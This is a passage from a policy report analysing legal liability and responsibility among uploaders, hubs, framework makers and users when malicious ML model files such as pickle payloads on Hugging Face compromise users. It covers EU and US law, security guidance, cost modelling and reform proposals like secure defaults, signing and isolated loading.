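Reporting is the only one of these duties already in force. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and these duties cover older products too.

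ENISA lists open-source software stewards alongside manufacturers as having to report under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the act leaves unclear when stewards must start. Article 14, the only reporting article that applies early, covers manufacturers. Article 24 extends reporting to stewards, but it applies only from December 2027. A cautious foundation acting as a steward would report now rather than wait until then.

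A malicious model on a hub doesn't necessarily trigger a report. If an attacker used one to bypass weights-only loading, there would be a flaw in PyTorch to report. But if the victim had turned on the remote-code flag, transformers would have worked as designed, so there would be no flaw to report.

Hubs have few duties under the act. According to its recitals, hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself count as supplying it. A hub becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software commercially. It would then have to check for the conformity mark and stop supplying products it believed were non-compliant. Hugging Face is a business, but most models on its hub are free files from other people, so it probably isn't their distributor.

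A hub is probably not a steward, because stewards support specific products and it would be hard to argue that Hugging Face keeps three million repositories viable. However, the law firm Linklaters noted that an earlier draft of the Commission's guidance gave hosting a collaboration platform as an example of sustained support.

### Who can claim for a defective product

Authorities enforce the Cyber Resilience Act, largely through fines. The revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law, deals with compensation for victims. Claimants must show that a product was defective and caused them damage, but not that its maker was careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers damage to natural persons. It applies only if the maker first sold or supplied the product after 9 December 2026, and the 1985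 directive still governs earlier products.

The new directive expressly includes software, whether installed or used online. Its recitals, as published by Lexaris, treat software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers. The recitals exclude information and "the mere source code of software". A file of model weights could count as either covered software or excluded material.

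Claimants can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. This list leaves out most of what malicious models have done so far. A firm can't claim, because it isn't a natural person. Its customers can, but not for records that a thief has only copied, because copying doesn't destroy or corrupt data. The directive would be more useful to a hobbyist whose family photographs a malicious model had deleted.

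The hobbyist would then need someone to sue. The directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity (recital reproduced in EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial, according to a chart by IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals. A company that builds an exempt component into a commercial product is liable for defects in that component. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, but a contract can't exclude liability under the directive.

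Courts will judge a product by the safety people are entitled to expect, taking into account foreseeable use and relevant cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer that ignores the secure-default rule after 2027 may therefore find it harder to defend against a compensation claim, though no court has yet had the chance to decide this.

### What a hub knows after a scan

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, protects companies that store information for their users from liability for what those users upload. To keep this protection, a host must act quickly to remove or block illegal content once it has actual knowledge of it. For damages claims, it must also do so once it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Hosts have no general duty to monitor what they store.

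A hub doesn't lose the protection just because it scans files. The act specifically allows voluntary investigations in good faith, because hosts would otherwise be legally safer not investigating.

It is less clear whether a scan result gives the hub knowledge of illegal content. *DITTO* found that Hugging Face's pickle scanner can mark harmless files as unsafe, so an unsafe label alone is weak evidence. A scan result that identifies working malware is much stronger evidence, as is a detailed report from a researcher. Under the act, a notice gives a host knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination.

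In May 2026, Hala Ali reported a model that Hugging Face had flagged but not removed. The flag alone might not have amounted to knowledge, but Ali's description of what the model did probably would have. Hugging Face usually responds to reports in about a day, which is very likely quick enough. If it left a reported model up for weeks, it would risk losing its legal protection for that model.

The file must also be illegal. Spreading malware to break into computers is a crime throughout the EU, but a researcher's demonstration file that only opens the calculator app may be lawful.

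The protection covers information from users, so it may not cover a hub's own statements. Hugging Face itself labelled two Skops attack files "Safe", and someone who relied on that label could argue that the protection doesn't apply to their claim. They would still have to show that Hugging Face was negligent or otherwise liable under national law, and deal with the disclaimers in its terms. The same applies to flaws in transformers, because Hugging Face makes that software. Neither argument seems to have been tested.

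### The United States

American victims mostly have to rely on contract law and negligence. Open-source licences make contract claims difficult. Transformers, for example, is released under the Apache License 2.0, which provides software "as is" and excludes most liability. PyTorch and scikit-learn have similar terms. Customers of a firm that uses the software never accepted these licences, so they could try to sue for negligence. But many state courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and customers would also have to persuade a court that someone who gave software away owed them a duty of care.

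Two federal statutes make claims against makers and hubs harder. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue an attacker, but they cannot use it to sue over negligent design or manufacture of software. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of its users' content. A hub's own "Safe" label probably falls outside that protection, and it may also fall outside similar protection in Europe.

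The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, including poor data security. A company that advertises a protection it doesn't provide is therefore more exposed to FTC action than one that promises no protection.

The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed a law to make software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions. It would have exempted open-source developers whose components end up in commercial products, but Congress passed no such law. In January 2026 the White House budget office loosened federal policy by withdrawing a rule that required agencies to obtain standard statements from their suppliers about secure development. Each agency now decides what to ask for.

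### Guidance that divides the work by role

Official guidance deals with model loading much more directly than any of these laws, but it is voluntary. In 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA, with partners in other countries, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The guidelines advise developers to treat other people's models as untrusted code, to scan and isolate them, and to check that any outside library has controls against loading untrusted models.

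These guidelines conflict with framework policies, such as Apache Spark's, that make users ultimately responsible. The agencies want providers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, because those users often can't see or understand the risks. Framework maintainers would then have to do more than publish a warning.

In SP 800-218A, published in 2024, the US standards agency NIST divides security work among organisations that produce models, those that build systems from them, and those that acquire the systems. It recommends checking where an outside model came from and whether anyone has altered it, and scanning it for malicious content before use. Few uploaders on Hugging Face sign their models, so it will often be impossible to check where a model came from.

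The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, distinguishes between developers, system operators, data custodians, end-users and people affected by a system. Under the code, developers should publish hashes of the model components they share so that others can check they have the right file. Operators who choose a poorly documented or poorly secured model should be able to justify the decision. Later that year, ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification (TS 104 223) on the code, and it has since developed the specification into a European standard (EN 304 223).

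The code has no separate role for model hubs. Hugging Face is a developer when it builds models and an operator when it runs them, but neither role fits its main business of hosting other people's files. The omission is odd because so many models reach users through hubs.

Voluntary guidance can have legal effects. A customer can write the ETSI standard into a contract, and a court can treat official advice as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. But a product that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act only if the EU has listed that standard in its Official Journal for that purpose.

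### A worked case

Suppose that in early 2027 an employee of a small EU firm downloads a malicious pickle model from Hugging Face. When the employee loads it with a free framework run by a non-profit foundation, the attacker's code copies customers' names, addresses and orders.

Clearly, the attacker has committed a crime and owes compensation, but this helps the victim only if someone can find the attacker and the attacker has money.

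If an attacker hijacked the account that uploaded the model, the account's owner may be innocent. An owner who used a weak password could still face a negligence claim under national law, but the outcome would be hard to predict.

Hugging Face is probably protected if it didn't know about the model and removed it promptly after a report. The firm's best argument against Hugging Face would be that it had labelled the file "Safe", or had received a detailed warning and done nothing. Even then, Hugging Face's terms exclude or cap most of what a business user could recover.

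The foundation is in the strongest legal position. It has no duty to ship secure defaults and can't be fined under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the product liability rules exempt its non-commercial software. It may have to report the attack if the model exploited a flaw in the framework. A company supplying the framework commercially would be in much the same position in early 2027, because the secure-default rule wouldn't yet apply and the product liability rules don't cover stolen data.

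The firm has the clearest duties under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It decides how to use its customers' data, so it has to protect that data with appropriate security measures. It would generally have to notify the data protection authority of the theft, and the customers if the risk to them was high. Customers can claim compensation from the firm for distress as well as financial loss.

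In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a successful attack doesn't prove that an organisation's security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its measures were appropriate. The court also decided that a well-founded fear that criminals will misuse stolen data can count as damage. A firm would struggle to prove that its measures were appropriate if an employee had loaded a stranger's pickle file on a machine with access to customer records, since framework maintainers and government agencies both recommend isolating untrusted models. It would have a better defence if it had isolated the model and the attacker had escaped through an unknown flaw.

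The customers can therefore sue the firm. It would then have to try to recover its costs from the others, with little chance of success.

An American firm would be in a similar position for different reasons. State laws would require it to tell customers about the theft, and the Federal Trade Commission could investigate its security. Customers who sued in federal court would have to show concrete harm, which is difficult if nobody has yet misused their data.

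### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The deal hasn't closed, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still aim to complete it in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory clearance. Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) says the US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. Because that question is about competition, an approval wouldn't mean that the department had assessed the security of Hugging Face's hub.

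Nvidia's planned acquisition of Hugging Face wouldn't by itself change Hugging Face's legal duties, because those depend on what a company does. Hugging Face would still be a host under the Digital Services Act, and its terms would stay in force until someone changed them. Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the hub would remain open to all model builders and hardware. He also wrote that Nvidia could help improve the platform's "reliability, safety, model evaluation", but made no specific commitment about malicious models.

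The purchase could still matter indirectly. If Nvidia changed how Hugging Face makes money from transformers, the library might more clearly count as a commercial product, which would have to ship with secure defaults. Fines could also be larger. The Cyber Resilience Act caps fines for the most serious violations at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If authorities counted the whole group's turnover, as EU competition authorities do, the cap would depend on Nvidia's revenue instead of Hugging Face's.

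Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models. After the purchase, one group would upload many of the models, run the hub and maintain a leading library for loading them. It could convert its own remaining pickle models to safetensors without persuading anyone else.

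## Arguments for shared responsibility and secure defaults

In the worked case, the firm that loaded the model bore most of the loss under the law, but that doesn't mean it was best placed to prevent the attack. Some people would put the main duty on users, others on framework makers or hubs, and others would divide it by what each party controls.

### Users: models are programs

Apache Spark's maintainers and Google's security team both treat loading a model as running a program. On this view, the user has to decide whether to load a model, because nobody can promise that a stranger's program is harmless and only the user knows what the model is for and what else is on the machine.

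Users know their own situation best, but that supports a narrower duty to limit the harm a malicious model could do. Someone who knows that a laptop holds patient records can load untrusted models on another machine, but that knowledge doesn't help them tell a harmless pickle file from a malicious one. The first premise also depends on the file format, which the uploader chooses.

Unpaid maintainers can also argue that users should accept the risk of using free software. They give it away under licences that exclude any warranty, and a duty to compensate victims might make them stop.

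This is a good reason not to make volunteers pay damages. It doesn't settle how their software should behave, because every loading function has some default, whether or not anyone paid for it. It also applies much less to companies such as Hugging Face, which offers transformers alongside its paid services.

### Makers: one change reaches every user

In Hugging Face's 2024 explanation of why it still allowed pickle, Nicolas Patry, who created safetensors, asked people to keep raising security problems with the maintainers of their favourite libraries, to "push secure defaults as much as possible upstream".

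The argument for secure defaults is that very many people load models through a few functions. If the makers of those functions change a default, they protect everyone who installs the update, including people who have never heard of pickle. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) adds that buyers and users bear most of the cost of software flaws and often can't see security features, so makers earn little by investing in them. If both claims are right, makers can do a lot to protect users but have too little incentive to do it, and someone needs to give them a stronger one.

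The principle of fail-safe defaults, which E. Glaser suggested in 1965, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, instead of permitting access unless a rule forbids it. If a list of permitted functions leaves out a harmless one, a model won't load and somebody complains, but if a list of forbidden functions leaves out a dangerous one, an attack can succeed and may go unnoticed. PyTorch's weights-only loading relies on a list of permitted functions, while model scanners mostly look for forbidden ones.

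A list of permitted functions can still be too broad. Keras's list approved whole modules, including functions that an attacker could use. Digregorio and colleagues add that such lists need continuous maintenance, and that strict limits can shift work back to users, who have to approve whatever the list omits.

Developers could have a duty to provide secure defaults without having to pay damages for every flaw. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, criticises proposals to make developers liable for security vulnerabilities but not for other defects, partly because the distinction is technically ambiguous. In the Keras dispute, for example, Google's security team declined to fix the way Keras ignored safe mode in old files, and Google then issued a vulnerability record for it.

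### Hubs: one check serves every download

One argument is that a hub should keep malicious models away from users because it sees every upload, can check a file once for everyone who will download it, and makes money because people trust it. In *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider*, Rosenzweig (2013) makes a similar argument about internet service providers, which could monitor traffic and stop malware more easily than their customers. Rosenzweig adds that making providers liable without giving them the authority to act would be unjust. Hubs already have that authority, since they can remove any file they host.

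The amount of work is a bigger obstacle. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and reported unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to figures that Digregorio and colleagues cite. Reviewing each of those models for ten minutes would take five people about a year. Given the price that Nvidia has agreed to pay for Hugging Face, the company could afford this. But ten minutes is too short for a review as thorough as the one that cleared the flair model.

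The argument therefore supports giving hubs a duty to investigate warnings, at least for popular models, and to remove malware promptly. It doesn't support requiring hubs to guarantee safety, because scanners miss attacks and hubs can't see files that people exchange elsewhere. A hub's profits help show that it can afford to act, but its checks may still fail.

### Dividing duties by control

Cloud computing companies publish shared responsibility models, under which the provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs the cloud, while the customer secures its own accounts, data and settings. The premise is that a party can only answer for what it controls. If the same premise were applied to machine learning models, uploaders would answer for the file format and their own passwords, hubs for scanning and labels, framework makers for what the loader accepts by default,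 and users for what the loading program can access on their machines. The British and American guidance similarly divides the work by role.

This is a sensible starting point, but a cloud customer has a contract with one company, which can point to a page listing each side's duties. Someone who loads a flair model depends on the uploader, the hub, PyTorch's maintainers and flair's maintainers, who may have no agreement with each other about security. Their control also overlaps. PyTorch's maintainers set the default, flair's maintainers override it, and the user can override flair with an environment variable that probably few people know about.

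Even in the cloud, default settings make it less clear how to divide responsibility between provider and customer. When Wiz broke into Hugging Face's servers, the attack relied on a default setting in Amazon's service that Hugging Face, as the customer, could have changed but apparently hadn't. If responsibility is divided according to control, choosing the default should therefore count as a form of control, even if the user can change the setting later.

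### The least-cost avoider

Economists who study the law call the party that could prevent a harm most cheaply the "least-cost avoider". They usually recommend making this party liable, so that it has a reason to act. American courts regularly cite the legal scholar and judge Guido Calabresi when they use the idea (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007, *Least-Cost Avoidance*).

Rosenzweig explains the least-cost avoider with the example of a railway whose engines throw sparks that can burn a farmer's hay. If the farmer can avoid the fire for $1,000 and the railway would have to spend $100,000 on its engines, the farmer is the least-cost avoider. If there are more than 100 such farmers along the line, their combined cost exceeds the railway's, so the railway is the least-cost avoider.

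If bargaining cost nothing, the railway and the farmers would agree on the cheapest solution whatever the law said. Rosenzweig argues that software users can't bargain like this because they accept standard terms, know less about the code than its maker, and have little influence individually. Rosenzweig thinks software makers and internet providers are probably the least-cost avoiders, but acknowledges that this depends on the facts, including how much a duty would slow down new software.

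To take invented numbers, suppose people use a framework to load 1,000,000 models a year, 1 load in 100,000 is malicious, and each malicious load costs $50,000. That makes ten attacks a year and an expected loss of $500,000, or 50 cents per load.

Suppose users load models a million times and lose an average of 50 cents per load to malicious files. Suppose also that a user can catch any malicious file by checking it for ten minutes. At $60 an hour, each check costs $10, so checking every load would cost $10 million to avoid $500,000 in losses.

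The framework's maintainers could instead build a secure default for $200,000. It would break 1% of loads, and each of those 10,000 failures would cost a user $15 in lost time, for a total of $150,000. The default would cost $350,000 in its first year. If it stopped every attack, it would save $150,000 that year compared with doing nothing, and $350,000 in each later year because the maintainers wouldn't have to build it again.

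| Choice | Total cost in the first year | Total cost in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Every user checks every load | $10 million | $10 million |
| Default that stops all attacks | $350,000 | $150,000 |
| Default that stops half the attacks | $600,000 | $400,000 |

A default that stops only half the attacks leaves $250,000 of losses, so it is $100,000 worse than doing nothing in the first year. It is $100,000 better in the second year, so it breaks even by the end of that year and comes out ahead from the third. This assumes that upkeep costs nothing. If the maintainers had to spend more than $100,000 a year updating it, the weaker default would never pay for itself.

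A hub might be able to prevent the harm more cheaply than the maintainers. If the million loads involved only 20,000 different files, the hub could do the ten-minute check once per file for $200,000. But it would have to know in advance which files people would load. Checking one file in each of Hugging Face's roughly 3.3 million repositories, at $10 each, would cost about $33 million.

Some users also have much more to lose than the average user and should check for themselves. A hospital that would lose $5 million in an attack has an expected loss of $50 per load, so a $10 check is worth it. The argument that users know their own situation best holds in cases like this.

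The result depends heavily on how many loads are malicious, which none of the studies measured. Two scans of Hugging Face found very different rates of malicious content. Malspark found one malicious repository in about 655,000. At that rate, the expected loss in the example would be about 8 cents per load, less than the 15 cents that the default costs in broken models. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* found 23 malicious files among 77,974, or about one in 3,400. At that rate, the expected loss would be almost $15 per load, and even checking by hand would be worthwhile if it worked. Both scans included files that few people may ever open, so neither figure is a rate per load.

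### Objections to secure defaults

Secure defaults break research code. A researcher may need a model that someone saved years ago in a format the new loader rejects, and the person who saved it may have left the field. The example assumes a loss of 15 minutes per failure. If each failure took half an hour, even a default that stopped every attack would do no better than break even in its first year. If each took more than 50 minutes, the losses from failures would exceed the losses from attacks every year. Makers can reduce the losses from failures by announcing the change early, as PyTorch did, and by reviewing the few functions that account for most of the failures.

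Another objection is that users will turn the protection off. In the example, the default has to stop 70% of attacks to break even in the first year, so it would fall short if more than 30% of the people who encountered a malicious file turned off the protection to load it. A library's maintainers can also turn it off for thousands of users at once, as flair's did. This is a reason to make exceptions narrow, since approving a single function for one model removes much less protection than turning off the whole check.

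A weak default could also do harm if it led people to drop better precautions. This worry is reasonable, since people in the Milan survey felt much more comfortable with safe mode on. But it is mainly an objection to the name, because a protection that isn't labeled "safe" gives people less reason to stop isolating strangers' models.

Sharing a duty can also mean that nobody performs it. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa study accidents that either of two parties could prevent alone, such as injuries from a dangerous product that the maker could make safer or the user could handle more carefully. Neither party knows the other's costs, so neither knows which of them a court would call the least-cost avoider. If one takes care, both are less likely to be liable, so each has a reason to leave the precautions to the other. They call this a "tragedy of common safety".

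They argue that fines work better than liability here, because a party that skips a required precaution pays the fine whether or not an accident follows. The EU's coming rule on secure defaults for commercial products works this way. Another remedy is to let the party that takes precautions recover the cost from the other. For free software, companies that depend on a framework could pay for its security work. In the example, the maintainers spend $200,000 and users receive all the benefit, so without such payments volunteers would have little financial reason to build the default.

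Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's model applies only partly here. In it, once one party takes care, the other doesn't need to, but a secure default and an isolated machine protect against different things. They also describe an ideal regulator, leaving out problems such as companies gaining influence over the rules. Still, their reasoning suggests that "shared responsibility" needs to give each party a specific task.

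### What happened when Microsoft blocked macros

Office documents can contain macros, small programs that automate tasks. Criminals have used them to spread malware since the 1990s, but Microsoft took more than 20 years to block them by default in files from the internet, as Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* points out.

Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would block an older kind of Excel macro, and in February 2022 that it would block VBA macros in files from the internet. That July, it reversed the VBA decision after some customers complained. Security experts objected, and Microsoft restored the block within weeks, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*.

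Attackers changed their methods quickly. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, a report by the security company Proofpoint, found that their use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns with VBA macros fell from just under 70 to just over 21, according to Computer Weekly. Over the same period, campaigns using container files (such as ISO and RAR archives) or Windows shortcut files rose by 175%.

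The change seems to have made a favourite method much less attractive to attackers, but these figures don't show how many victims it saved. Proofpoint counted the campaigns it observed, and Microsoft was still introducing the block during the period, so some attackers may have reacted to the announcements. Without the starting number for the other file types, it isn't clear whether attacks fell overall.

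Macros were also a far more common threat than malicious models appear to be. The security company Expel found that 82% of the pre-ransomware incidents in its report on early 2022 began with macro-enabled Word documents or zipped JavaScript files, according to IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022). A default that breaks some legitimate files is easier to justify when attacks are that common.

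Microsoft made it harder for Office users to enable blocked macros on impulse. The warning described in Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* has a "Learn More" button that leads to an explanation of the risk. Users can still enable macros, but Computer Weekly notes that they have to click through and read more first. PyTorch's error message, by contrast, shows users which setting to change.

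Office also treats files from the internet differently from other files, whereas PyTorch applies the same default to every file. Framework makers could copy Office's approach if download tools marked models from strangers. The loader could then be strict with marked models and more relaxed with a researcher's own old files. But this would not have stopped the ByteDance intern, whose malicious files came from inside the company.

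Malicious models may follow the same course as macros. Several attackers in 2026 used scripts, custom Python code or chat templates instead of pickle. They may have been avoiding PyTorch's new default or following users to newer formats. Either way, a secure default for pickle covers a shrinking part of the problem.

### Proposals for reform

| Proposal | Who has to act | What it leaves uncovered |
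|---|---|---|
| Ban pickle on hubs | Hubs, and uploaders who must convert files | Custom code, chat templates, files from elsewhere |
| Explicit opt-in for old formats | Makers of frameworks and other libraries | People who opt in, or whose library does it for them |
| Honest scanner labels | Hubs and scanner makers | Attacks that the scanners miss |
| Signed models | Uploaders, hubs and users | Malicious or careless signers |
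| Isolated loading | Users, or the companies that run their machines | Data inside the isolated environment; escapes from it |

Banning all pickle files immediately would be very disruptive, because many popular older models have no safer format. Banning only new pickle uploads would be much easier, since few popular new repositories contain pickle files. Hugging Face already tells developers not to use pickle in production systems. It could convert older models itself on an isolated machine and offer users the converted files, instead of waiting for owners who may have abandoned their repositories. Someone would still have to check that the converted models worked properly.

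Digregorio and colleagues recommend that developers require users to opt in explicitly to insecure old formats, after a clear warning. This works badly if a library turns those formats on for everyone. Library maintainers could instead use PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues that fits the list of permitted functions to each library. It adds about 2.6% to loading time. It still refuses some harmless models, and an attacker could try to misuse the functions it permits.

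Digregorio and colleagues also ask hubs to report scan results more transparently. Hugging Face could replace "Safe" with "no known threat found" and show "not checked" when no scanner supports a format. This is probably the easiest proposal to implement, and it would have corrected the misleading labels on the Skops attack files. But scanners often return no verdict, so users might see "not checked" often enough to ignore it. A hub could make the label more useful by asking users to confirm before they download an unchecked file in a format that can run code.

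A model's signature proves where the file came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but an attacker can sign a malicious model too. Google recommends that uploaders sign their models but notes that signatures "do not guarantee the absence of malicious intent from the developer".

Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software, avoids the need to look after a permanent secret key. It works like this for models:

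1. The uploader logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or Microsoft, and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes.
2. The uploader's software computes a hash of the model's files and signs it.
3. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where the account's owner can look for signatures they didn't make.
4. The user's software checks that the downloaded files match the signed hash and that the expected person signed it.

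On a powerful server, signing takes about 1.5 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and about half an hour for the 405-billion version. A hub could make signing part of every upload. But if it used its own accounts to identify signers, someone who hijacked an account could sign as its owner. The public log would help the owner discover this only if they checked it.

Nvidia signs every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). But a signature protects users only if someone checks it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that operators still have to set up checks on downloaded models themselves, although Red Hat distributes a tool that can check signatures before a model server starts.

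Signatures also need to cover every file in a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that people often sign only some files, such as the weights, so an attacker can change a template without invalidating the signature. Signing every file would prevent this, but it is rare on open hubs. The original signature also stops matching when someone converts the model to another format, including from pickle to safetensors, so whoever converts it has to sign the new version.

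Signing would help most against impersonation. If OpenAI had signed its models and users' software had checked for its signature, the fake Privacy Filter repository would have failed that check. Signing would do little to protect someone who knowingly chose a model from an unknown uploader.

Loading models on an isolated machine limits the damage from malicious code even if nobody recognises it, whether the code is in a pickle file or a custom Python file. A firm can set up the machine once and use it for every model. But a model needs data to work on, and malicious code can read that data and, if the machine has internet access, send it to the attacker. Isolation can also fail, as Wiz showed on Hugging Face's servers.

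Framework makers could take over some of the security work from users. A loading function could read a pickle file in a separate process with no internet connection and no access to saved passwords, then pass only the model's weights back to the main program. This would suit models whose architecture is already in a trusted library. A model that needs its uploader's Python code would have to stay isolated for as long as it ran.
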